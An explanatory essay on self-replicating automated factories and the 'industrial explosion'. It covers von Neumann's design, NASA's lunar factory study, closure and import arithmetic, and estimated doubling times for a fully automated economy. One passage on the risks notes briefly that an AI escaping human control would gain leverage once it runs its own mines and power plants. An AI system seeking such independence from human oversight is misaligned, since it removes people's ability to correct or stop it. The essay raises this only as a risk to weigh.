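# Self-replicating automated factories and the difficulty of restraining a technology that many countries can build

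## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating factory system is a group of mines, power plants, factories and robots that together can make all their own parts and build more of themselves. No such system exists. Robots already work in the factories that make robots, but people still do much of the mining, hauling, assembly and repair. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models the future number of humanoid machines, but has to treat robots that produce robots as a hypothetical case with no production data behind it.

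Interest in self-replicating factories has grown with progress in artificial intelligence. If AI could run machines well enough to do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, factories could build more factories without human workers, and physical production could double repeatedly. Writers on the subject call this fast and possibly accelerating growth an industrial explosion. Some of them also claim that a common decision not to build such a system would be hard to keep, because many countries could build one and each would gain greatly from it.

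The idea of a self-replicating machine is much older than modern AI. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that picked parts from a stockroom, assembled a copy of itself and gave the copy its instructions. The recent literature considers replication by many machines together. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its authors call rough, describes a whole set of factories that replicates as its machines make parts for one another, though no single robot copies itself.

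### Five conditions

The fullest short statement of the claim comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, and that some country would always choose to go ahead. To get from capable AI to that conclusion, five things have to hold:

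1. AI can do the physical as well as the cognitive work of production.
2. Factories and robots can then make more of themselves.
3. Their output doubles fast, in a year or a few years rather than in decades.
4. Many states can build or buy the means.
5. States gain so much from going ahead that common restraint breaks down.

Any of these ideas could be wrong. AI might master office work but remain too clumsy or too expensive for building sites. A factory system might make nearly everything it needs but still depend on one component from an industry that employs people, and then it could grow no faster than that industry. Output might double every fifteen years, which would be remarkable by historical standards but would leave governments time to react. Perhaps only two or three states could gather the resources to build such a system, and restraint would then require agreement only among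 them. Or governments might hold back even if the gains were real.

A chain like this is weaker than any of its links. Someone who gives each condition four chances in five, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole only about one chance in three. (The four in five is an illustration. Nobody has measured it.)

Much of the disagreement between economists and people who expect explosive growth is about whether AI will ever do all the work. In his more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. He grants that such a forecast may be right, but regards it as a claim about technology rather than economics. He objects that one widely cited estimate, which put AI's contribution to US output at about 1% over a decade, essentially assumed that AI would keep its 2023 abilities.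 But his own calculation assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that full automation will happen. Grilo's forum post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) similarly argues that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

The conditions also depend on each other, especially speed and restraint. A country that starts two years before an otherwise identical rival has four times the rival's production if output doubles every year, but only about 15% more if it doubles every ten years. A government might well accept a 15% disadvantage for the sake of caution, but it would be less likely to accept a fourfold one. Anyone who doubts the fast doubling times therefore also has reason to doubt that restraint would break down.

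### Exponential growth and the shortage of workers

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size. If it grows at a steady rate *g* per year, its size after *t* years is its starting size times e^(*gt*), and its doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. The doubling time is 23 years at a rate of 3% per year and one year at a rate of 0.69 per year.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. An economy that doubles every 23 years takes 230 years to grow that much, and one that doubles every year takes ten. Exponential growth is also easy to overlook at the start. Suppose the seed, the first stock of robots and factories from which the system grows, has a thousandth of the capacity of a country's existing industry. It would barely show in the national statistics for most of the first ten doublings. After the tenth, it would roughly match the existing industry, and after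 the eleventh it would be about twice as large.

Robots wear out, so robot-made production sustains its own growth only if it adds new robots faster than old ones retire. Zaccone and his co-authors express this as a ratio that must be above one. The ratio is the rate at which one working robot contributes to the production of new robots, divided by the rate at which robots retire. If robots last eight years on average, each must contribute more than an eighth of a new robot per year. If each contributes half a robot per year, the stock grows at 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 per year and doubles in a little under two years. In their full model, each robot's contribution can also rise or fall as the stock grows. Growth speeds up if the contribution rises, and stops at some finite number of robots if it falls, for instance because good sites or materials run short. Forethought expects a rise for a while,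 since manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them.

The main reason industry does not already grow like this is that nobody can manufacture workers. If a workshop has a hundred machinists and a hundred lathes, a second hundred lathes would add very little, because no one would be there to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes human labour as the complement of machines, meaning that as machines accumulate, the number of people eventually limits what they can produce. The supply of people grows slowly. A fit by Zaccone's team to the United Nations' central projection has world population growing by about 0.9% a year in 2025 and 0.5% by 2050. Even at the higher rate, a doubling would take nearly 80 years.

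This also explains why modern economies reinvest so little. According to Binder, the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Additional factories would stand empty because there would be no one to staff them. Standard growth theory therefore attributes lasting growth in rich countries to new ideas, which let the same workers produce more. Binder replies that the theory assumes a workforce that no one can build. Once factories can make robot workers along with everything else, an economy can grow by adding more of both, without new science. The logic is sound, provided the robots really can replace the workers.

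### AGI and robots

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because an AI that designed gearboxes as well as an engineer, but at ten times the engineer's salary, would change very little in a gearbox factory. Binder uses a definition of this kind. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to meeting it, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead require performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which an AI could achieve without replacing any manual workers.

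So the claim needs a reason to think that a system able to do cognitive work could also do physical work. Binder argues that doing all remote jobs already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that a system with those skills could operate machinery if someone provided it. He adds that hardware has not been the obstacle for a long time. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

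That is good evidence that crude hands under skilled control can do skilled work. It is weaker evidence about ordinary factory work at ordinary speed because, as Binder acknowledges, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work because the tasks are more varied, the physical world adds difficulties, and data are scarce. Office work leaves documents and screen recordings, while someone has to pay to record physical tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected better AI to fix much of the problem. Binder reports that systems in 2026 could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The first factory that needs no people may come years after AGI.

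In this debate, "robot" means any machine that does physical work under computer control, including factory arms, driverless trucks, excavators, cranes and manipulators on wheels. Humanoids attract most of the attention. Forethought expects strong early demand for them, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, because most equipment today is designed for the human body. Later, special-purpose machines would probably be more efficient. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder bases his cost estimates on humanoids as a cautious stand-in, but notes that an autonomous van makes more sense than a humanoid driving an ordinary one.

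Forecasts of humanoid numbers are a poor guide to whether machines can replicate themselves. In the main scenario from Zaccone's team, the number of humanoids grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. Both figures come from other people's estimates, and the count leaves out industrial arms and autonomous vehicles. Human-organised industry does all the manufacturing in this scenario, so there could be a billion humanoids and still no group of machines that can make its own replacements.

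### Restraint, and why anyone would want it

Restraint means that a state able to build a self-replicating factory system does not build one, or keeps it below some size. A state can choose this for itself, by law or by refusing permits. Several states can agree on it, or some states can force it on another by cutting off supplies, by sabotage or by military attack. A state acting alone needs only its own resolve, whereas parties to an agreement need a way to know that the others are keeping it, and states that coerce another need power over it. These forms often overlap, since a few states that agree among themselves must still decide what to do about everyone else. Binder has no doubt that regulation would slow deployment, but he thinks preventing it would be very hard.

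Restraint would mean giving up benefits. Researchers at Forethought say cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and Binder estimates that bringing the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The case for restraint rests on risks that would have to outweigh these benefits. The same factories could make weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a nuclear war would be even more destructive if the world economy produced a thousand times more warheads than exist today, an increase of about ten doublings. AI systems might also escape human control. An AI is in a weak position against people while it depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs, but not once it runs its own mines and power plants. Researchers at Forethought think many routes to an AI takeover pass through new physical infrastructure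 of this sort. Growth could also damage the environment. Coal is plentiful enough to fuel a great deal of it, but Binder expects that burning coal on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He also worries that a government that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers has less reason to listen to its citizens.

These fears do not all call for the same restraint. Someone worried about warheads might accept a vast automated industry if there were a reliable way to check that it builds only houses. That check would not reassure someone worried about AI takeover, who cares about who controls the machines, whatever they make. For the climate, the source of the energy matters most.

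### Two ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Software can copy itself, as computer worms do and as some researchers fear that AI systems might. It can spread very quickly, but it makes nothing physical and can run only on computers that already exist. Forethought argues that a developer who has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies of it, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of robots. The defences against self-copying software are network security and the ability to switch computers off. Defences against a factory system can instead rely on its need for land, ore, heavy equipment and a great deal of electricity, all of which are hard to hide and slow to assemble. Either danger could arise without the other, but they could combine if an AI system outside human control gained a factory system.

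The other idea is "grey goo", a name used since the 1980s for microscopic machines that multiply by consuming the biosphere. A self-replicating factory system would consist of industrial plant of ordinary kind and size, and Binder's estimates are based entirely on present-day production methods. Forethought treats nanotechnology, meaning construction by machines at a very small scale, as a separate stage that might come after autonomous robot factories. The note mentions doubling times of days or weeks, based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, mainly in connection with that distant stage. Many people think grey goo is impossible, but that alone is no reason to reject the claim about factories.

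## What a group of factories must make in order to copy itself

Many people once doubted that a machine could copy itself, even in principle. Some argued that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as a car plant makes cars. Others argued that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. Since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

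John von Neumann's design avoids the regress. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, review it at length. Reduced to its logic, the machine has four parts:

- A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions specifies.
- A copier duplicates the instructions without acting on them.
- A controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
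- The instructions, on a tape, specify a constructor, a copier and a controller. They do not specify the tape.

Replication takes three steps. First, the controller runs the tape through the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. This offspring is inactive, and its memory is empty. Next, the controller runs the same tape through the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark and places the duplicate in the offspring's memory. Finally, the controller switches on the offspring, which can then begin the same three steps.

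The machine therefore uses the tape twice, once as commands to follow and once as data to copy. The copier can duplicate a tape that contains no description of itself, just as an office photocopier can duplicate the plans for a photocopier without following them. Living cells also use DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it in a separate process. Von Neumann lectured on his scheme several years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

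John von Neumann could describe his first version, a machine in a stockroom of parts, only informally. For a proof, he used a more abstract model suggested by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. It was a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, where a square's next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern in such a grid could construct a duplicate of itself. This answers the logical objections to self-replication but helps very little with the engineering, because nothing in the grid has weight, wears out or has to be mined. As Freitas and Gilbreath point out, even construction is a kind of information processing there.

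Von Neumann also noticed that the choice of parts can make self-replication trivial. The 1982 NASA report gives the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into another robot that is already complete except for that fuse. The first robot reproduces in a sense, but somebody else has done nearly all the work. So when someone claims that machines are copying themselves, it matters what parts the machines start with.

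### A factory on the Moon

NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored the study in the summer of 1980. Its replication team set out to design a factory that could start from lunar soil and sunlight. The Moon attracted them because it has plentiful minerals and some advantages for manufacturing. They wanted the factory to be as automatic as possible because human workers there would be expensive and in danger. A seed of 100 tonnes, roughly the combined lunar payload of four Apollo missions, would land and spend a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year. The design has eight subsystems:

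| Subsystem | Work | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots fix their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from soil | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds and repairs machines | 6–7 |
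| Computers | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Generates electricity | 22 |

The estimated totals range from 63 to 146 tonnes in mass and from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts in power. Most of the uncertainty lies in the chemical plant, which also uses most of the power. Refining is a larger job than assembly.

The team in this study assumed a replication time of one year and then estimated the machinery needed to achieve it. The study is therefore not good evidence that a factory could copy itself in a year, though people sometimes cite it as such. The team also chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, between earlier estimates ranging from 15 to 433 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

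The growth calculations still show how much depends on when new machinery goes to work. There are 512 factories after ten working years if each factory builds a complete copy of itself alone, but 12,367, about 24 times as many, if every finished factory helps build the next one. Growth is then nearly continuous at a rate of 1 per year, which means a doubling time of 0.69 years instead of one year. The machines work no faster in the second case, but they spend less time idle while the rest of a copy is built.

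The team also proposed reaching full replication in stages, with the machines receiving less processed supplies at each stage. In the early stages, a robot would assemble copies of itself from ready-made components. Later it would receive only ingots, bars and sheets of metal, and in the last stage only ores and soil. They expected each later stage to be much harder than the one before. A robot that receives sheet metal instead of finished panels needs a press to shape the panels. To copy itself, the system must then be able to make the press too.

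### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can make for itself. The NASA team asked whether a system could handle matter, energy and information in all the ways its own construction requires. They then considered materials and parts separately, which gives four kinds of closure:

- Materials closure: the system can extract every element and produce every alloy and chemical that its machines contain or use.
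- Parts closure: it can make and assemble every component, down to the screws.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in the right form, for all of this.
- Information closure: it can direct the whole process without outside control.

The system must make each part in sufficient quantity and fast enough to build the next copy. A plant that can produce one good bearing a week is still far from closure if the next copy needs a thousand of them this year. Closure still allows the system to take in sunlight and ore, provided that it collects them itself.

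Equipping a factory to make a missing part usually introduces other parts that it cannot make. If the factory cannot make electric motors, its designers might add a winding machine, but that machine also contains parts the factory cannot make. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to produce it. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of half a new kind, the first round adds 500 kinds, the next adds 250, and the total approaches 2,000. With an average of nine-tenths of a new kind per part, the total approaches 10,000. With an average of one or more, the total grows without limit.

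We know that the process can end because the world's machines, together with the people who run them, already make all the world's machines. In that sense the world economy has full closure, but in 1982 nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. A lunar seed has to be tiny because launching it is expensive. A system on Earth could be as large as a country's whole industrial base, which makes closure of materials and parts much easier, though replacing the people who run the machines is a separate problem.

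### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Freitas and Gilbreath report that earlier studies of space manufacturing found 90 to 96% closure attainable. Those studies covered factories that make particular products rather than copies of themselves, so the figure does not directly apply to a self-replicating system. The NASA team concluded that full closure is achievable in principle but that partial closure might be more practical in the near term. Engineers in the field call the missing parts "vitamins", because the system needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. The usual examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

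One reason for the difficulty is that machines contain small amounts of rare elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each tonne of machinery. For any one element the answer is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Suppose that half the mass of the machinery is iron. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so four tonnes of soil yield enough for one tonne of machinery. If the machinery is also 1% copper, and the soil contains only 14 parts of copper per million, the factory must process about 750 tonnes. (The shares of iron and copper in the machinery are illustrations. The soil figures come from the NASA report.)

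In the full calculation, more than 90% closure required only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery. Complete closure required 45 tonnes for a factory designed to use 18 elements, and 2,984 tonnes for one that used the 84 elements in an estimate based on American industry. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might well be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%.

On Earth this penalty is smaller, because geology has concentrated copper into ores and mines already exist. Complicated parts are a harder problem. *Advanced Automation* allowed for electronics only in outline. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar manufacturing, states the general condition that a fully closed factory has to make every component and every tool that makes the components. A chip weighs a few grams, but making it requires very pure silicon, dozens of chemicals and an entire plant of specialised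 machines, which themselves contain chips. A grinder accurate enough to make good bearings also needs good bearings to run.

Chip factories also cannot be made arbitrarily small. Even the simple acid-leaching equipment in the lunar design had a minimum practical mass of about a tonne, and many other subsystems in the 100-tonne seed could not have been made much smaller without a complete redesign. It therefore makes sense for a small seed to import chips, though building a chip factory may make sense for a system the size of a national economy if the designs, the equipment and enough demand are available.

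### What 4% of imports amounts to

An import share of 4% sounds like near-independence. Suppose that a 100-tonne seed can make 96% of its own mass. Its first copy requires 4 tonnes of imports, which would fit on one truck. But the system doubles each time, and so do the imports:

| Doubling | Mass at the start (tonnes) | Imports at 96% closure (tonnes) | Imports at 99% closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
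| 1st | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 2nd | 200 | 8 | 2 |
| 5th | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10th | 51,200 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 20th | 52 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |

The tenth doubling requires 2,048 tonnes of chips, bearings and instruments. If the supplier can deliver at most that much each year, the system can add only 51,200 tonnes a year from then on. The next doubling takes two years and the one after it four, as growth changes from exponential to linear.

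Raising closure to 99% cuts imports to a quarter, but this only delays their growth by two doublings. The system needs the same 2,048 tonnes of imports at its twelfth doubling instead of its tenth, which is two years later if it doubles every year. Only complete closure, or imports that anyone can easily make, removes the dependence.

Whoever supplies the imports can therefore stop the growth by refusing to sell, and existing machines will eventually fail without replacement parts. But the imported parts are light, so an owner who expects an embargo can stockpile them. Ten doublings take 4,092 tonnes in total, which a government could buy in advance and store in a few warehouses. Twenty doublings take about 4.2 million tonnes, which would be much harder to buy quietly. The owner could also redesign the machines to use cruder parts, or use some of the growing system's output to build the missing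 industry. An embargo therefore works best when there are few suppliers and they act before the system is large enough to support its own chip plants.

Mass is also a poor measure of how much a system depends on imports. A system that makes 99.99% of its own mass will still stop without imports if the other 0.01% is the only controller that works in its excavators. One that makes 90% may be quite secure if it imports only ordinary steel.

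### People as an import

The same arithmetic applies to human supervisors. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a factory that makes its simpler machinery from local materials, imports the most complicated machinery from Earth and relies on people for direction. On Mars or Mercury a crew of astronauts would operate it, and the crew would have to grow along with the factory. If a system needs one supervisor for every 100 tonnes of plant, a 100-tonne seed needs one person. After ten doublings it needs 1,024 people, and after twenty doublings it needs more than a million. By then its growth is limited by the same shortage of workers that limits ordinary industry.

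Shubov chose a guided factory because he doubted that anyone could build a fully automatic one soon. He thought a fully automatic factory might require technology that people in 2021 could not imagine. Even for the guided version, he suggested that designing the machinery to shape and assemble parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. He gives no derivation for that figure, but the NASA team also expected closure to take many rounds of difficult design work. AGI would matter most directly here, since it could supply expert-years in large numbers, though the designs would still need to be built and tested.

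The NASA team did not expect full automation on Earth in the near term, because they thought it would go only as far and as fast as it was profitable. Replacing the last few workers on the Moon saves the cost of keeping people alive in a vacuum, but in a factory on Earth it saves only their wages, which may be less than the cost of the machines needed.

### How far robots make robots today

Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu FANUC had announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka, due to open in November 1980, where robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention. The company expected the plant to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors, and $300 million worth after five years with 200. It said an ordinary machine factory with the same output would employ more than ten times as many people.

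These forecasts were made before the plant opened. Even if accurate, they describe a large saving of labour inside one building. Output would rise more than fourfold while the staff doubled, so the plant would still need more people as it grew. The forecasts also left out the workers who mined, refined and machined the materials and parts the plant bought.

One much publicised case is robot maker UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, southern China. According to Gasgoo's trade report *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots"* (2026), it started production on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year and one robot leaving the line every ten minutes. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the same figures, but this is not independent confirmation, since Global Times' *'Robots building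 robots'* attributes them to UBTECH's own announcement.

The two numbers are consistent, since making 10,000 robots at one every ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 eight-hour days. But the plant may not run at that rate. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the new capacity is more than five times its recent rate of sales. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức also cautions in *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* that actual output will depend on orders and costs.

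The humanoids in the plant mostly load and carry materials and stack and unstack pallets, working with human staff. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robot arms, lifting aids, driverless carts and rotating worktables. A finished humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and Kiến Thức says the arms help workers drive them. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work robots do, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much each robot contributes to making new ones. That contribution determines whether a stock of robots can sustain its own growth.

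UBTECH's humanoids are also slow. The Korean journalist 최 describes an October 2026 visit to the company's showroom in *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*. A guide there said the Walker S2 model worked at about 30 to 40% of a person's efficiency and expected it to match people in three to five years. The first figure is more trustworthy, because a company showing off its product has little reason to understate what it can do now. The robot could still be useful at that speed, since three shifts at a third of human speed produce about as much in a day as one worker on one shift, provided the robot can do the job at all.

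On the NASA team's scale, Liuzhou belongs to the early stages, in which machines assemble copies from components that others have made, and people still do part of the assembly. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice-president, told Global Times that without China's supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up all cost advantage. Measured by closure, the Liuzhou plant alone is far from self-replication, and the supply chain around it is much closer but still employs many people.

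That supply chain is growing quickly. China produced 635,056 industrial robots from January to July 2026, 28.5% more than in the same months of 2025, according to National Bureau of Statistics figures reported by Global Times. These are mainly arms and other conventional machines. Humanoids remain a small addition. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* cites an estimate by MERICS, a German research institute on China, that the country made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, and notes that other estimates differ because companies define humanoids differently.

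At 28.5% growth a year, robot production doubles in a little under three years, with human workers throughout the supply chain. A small industry can grow this fast because it buys steel, motors and chips and hires staff from a much larger economy. A self-replicating factory system would have to include the steelworks, mines and power stations, all growing at the same pace.

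## How fast a fully automated industrial system could double

A fully automated industrial system would have to expand its steelworks, mines, power stations and robot plants together, so its doubling time depends on how much industry it takes to build more. No working system exists to measure, so the published estimates are calculated from the prices and statistics of today's economy, on the assumption that machines do all the work. Most give doubling times between a few months and about two years. They differ in how much of the supply chain they include and how much improvement in the machines they assume.

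### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The simplest estimate compares the cost of a robot with the value of its work. Forethought considers humanoid robots that can do every physical task as well as a person, under the control of cheap and capable AI. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, tripling the hours, and its designers could aim for twice the average worker's hourly output. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

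In one respect, the payback time overstates the doubling time. If earnings from robots went continuously into new robots that started work at once, the growth rate would be one divided by the payback time, or 2.4 per year. At that rate, the number of robots would double every three and a half months.

But the payback time applies to a single buyer, who can use a factory, power grid and tools that already exist. For the number of robots to keep doubling, all of these must double too, since a robot driver, for example, earns nothing without a truck. The price of robots' work will also fall below a human wage once robots are plentiful.

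Forethought corrects for some of this. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the factories have to double in one year, one year of production must cover the whole cost, so the charge is ten times as large. For a doubling in two years, it is five times as large. Suppose that the factory accounts for $20,000 of the $100,000. The robot then needs about 1.1 years to earn its own cost and its share of a new factory. If the factory accounted for the entire price, it would need about two years. (The $20,000 is an illustration.)

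Factories now take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks to build one, so Forethought raises its estimate to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because human cognitive work might make up half the cost of a robot today and AI would do that work very cheaply. The one-half figure is an assumption, and Forethought puts less weight on this method than on a comparison of capital with output.

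### Capital and yearly output

In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, according to the official statistics that Forethought uses. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it bought. If manufacturers had made only new factories and machines, they would have needed about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to match what they already had. With continuous reinvestment, their capital would have grown at a rate of 0.48 per year (2.6/5.4). If 8% of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would have been 0.40 per year, and the capital would have doubled in 1.7 years.

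Forethought expects the long construction times of complex factories to slow this down a little. It notes that the calculation ignores the cost of labour, but thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots. It then shortens the doubling time by a factor of two to four, because capable AI could run the same equipment better, and arrives at roughly a year or less. Most of the reduction from two years to one depends on that judgement. It concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take on the order of a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong, but their makers, like China's robot industry, could draw on a much larger economy.

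The comparison also leaves out a lot of capital, because manufacturers buy ore, electricity, transport and buildings from other industries, which would have to double too. Much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and fuel, so the average is a poor guide to the firms that make machines. A better estimate has to trace purchases through the whole economy.

### An economy with two products

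Input-output tables make it possible to estimate how fast such a system could double. For example, suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can make either 2 tonnes of steel or one new machine, and each new machine requires 2 tonnes of steel.

If one machine can build another in a year, but making the steel for it takes a second machine a year, then half the machines must make steel, and 100 machines produce 50 new ones a year. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the net gain is 40, so the growth rate is 0.4 per year and the doubling time is 1.7 years. Ignoring steelmaking and wear would give a doubling time of one year.

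The same answer comes from two equations. Let *m* be the number of machines built per year and *s* the tonnes of steel:

s = 2m

m = (g + 0.1) × (s/2 + m)

The first equation sets steel output equal to the steel the machine-builders use. In the second, s/2 + m is the number of machines at work, since each steelmaking machine produces 2 tonnes and each machine-builder produces one machine. New machines must cover both growth and wear. Substituting 2m for s gives m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g = 0.4.

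For a real economy there is one equation per industry, and economists write them together as

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Per unit of output, A holds the materials and services each industry uses up, D what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it must have. Households do not appear because the economy reinvests everything. Rearranging gives Tx = (1/g)x, where T = (I − A − D)⁻¹B and I is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of T is 1/g, where g is the maximum growth rate. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, this eigenvalue corresponds to a mix of industries in which every output is positive. In the steel economy it is 2.5 years, which is in effect the payback time of the whole system, including its supply chain.

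### What the American tables give

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to a fully automated economy, using the American tables for 2017, which divide production into 398 industries. The capital statistics cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each industry gets its group's average. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which firms rely on but don't own.

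He then replaces the workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. Data centres provide the computing for both physical and office work. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which is the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate. His plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand.

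The results depend on how intensively factories run. "Emergency utilization" is the output that plants could sustain in a wartime mobilisation, running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. The 168-hour week assumes that plants never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. Each row of the table adds one complication, with doubling times in brackets.

| | Rate per year, emergency utilization | Rate per year, 168 hours a week |
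|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| With robots and computing | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| With building delays | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| With consumption | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

An economy that reinvested everything would double in roughly 9 to 14 months. If factories ran only the hours that American plants run now, the annual growth rate after accounting for delays would be 0.45, and doubling would take about a year and a half.

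On these figures a robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy takes most of a year to double, even before delays. Robots would make up only 1.4% of its output and data centres 0.5%, against 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Cheaper robots would therefore speed up growth very little, though much more expensive ones would slow it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the annual growth rate at emergency utilization from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Binder's statement that such an increase would not affect growth significantly therefore seems too strong.

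For consumption, the calculation uses a standard formula for how much a society should save:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

In this formula g is the maximum growth rate, ρ is a discount for impatience and for the risk of losing everything, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, for instance, a maximum rate of 0.95 becomes 0.57. Binder also gives a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, and so does the flow of goods to people.

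This calculation is less certain than Leontief's steel forecast, which concerned an ordinary economy five years ahead, because it involves a mix of industries unlike any that has existed. Machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and Binder warns against taking such shares literally because prices would shift. He also assumes that each industry keeps its present mix of inputs at any scale, and that the economy makes all its own inputs without trade. An industry in the table can include thousands of different products, and a shortage of one of them would not show up in the average. The calculation is good evidence that buildings and machines in general do not take decades to reproduce, but it cannot rule out problems with a particular component.

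A fully automated industrial system leaves no essential task to people. Using standard growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if research stayed as it is. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links (tasks that are hard to automate) limit explosive growth. These claims are compatible, since full automation means that no weak links remain. Binder thinks a few weak links would matter less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each. After that, growth would again depend on the number of workers, unless the last tasks had been automated by then.

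All these rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth. Today's economy, which has many services and few machine-tool makers, would first need several years of rebuilding.

### Building delays

A factory produces nothing until it is finished, and a delay costs more the faster everything else is growing. Suppose that capital could produce new capital at a rate *a* per year if the new capital went to work immediately, but that it needs *L* years to come into use. What enters service today left the workshop L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). Growth therefore has to satisfy

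g = a × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so one solves the equation by guessing g, working out the right-hand side and trying again with the result. For a = 0.8:

| Delay (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
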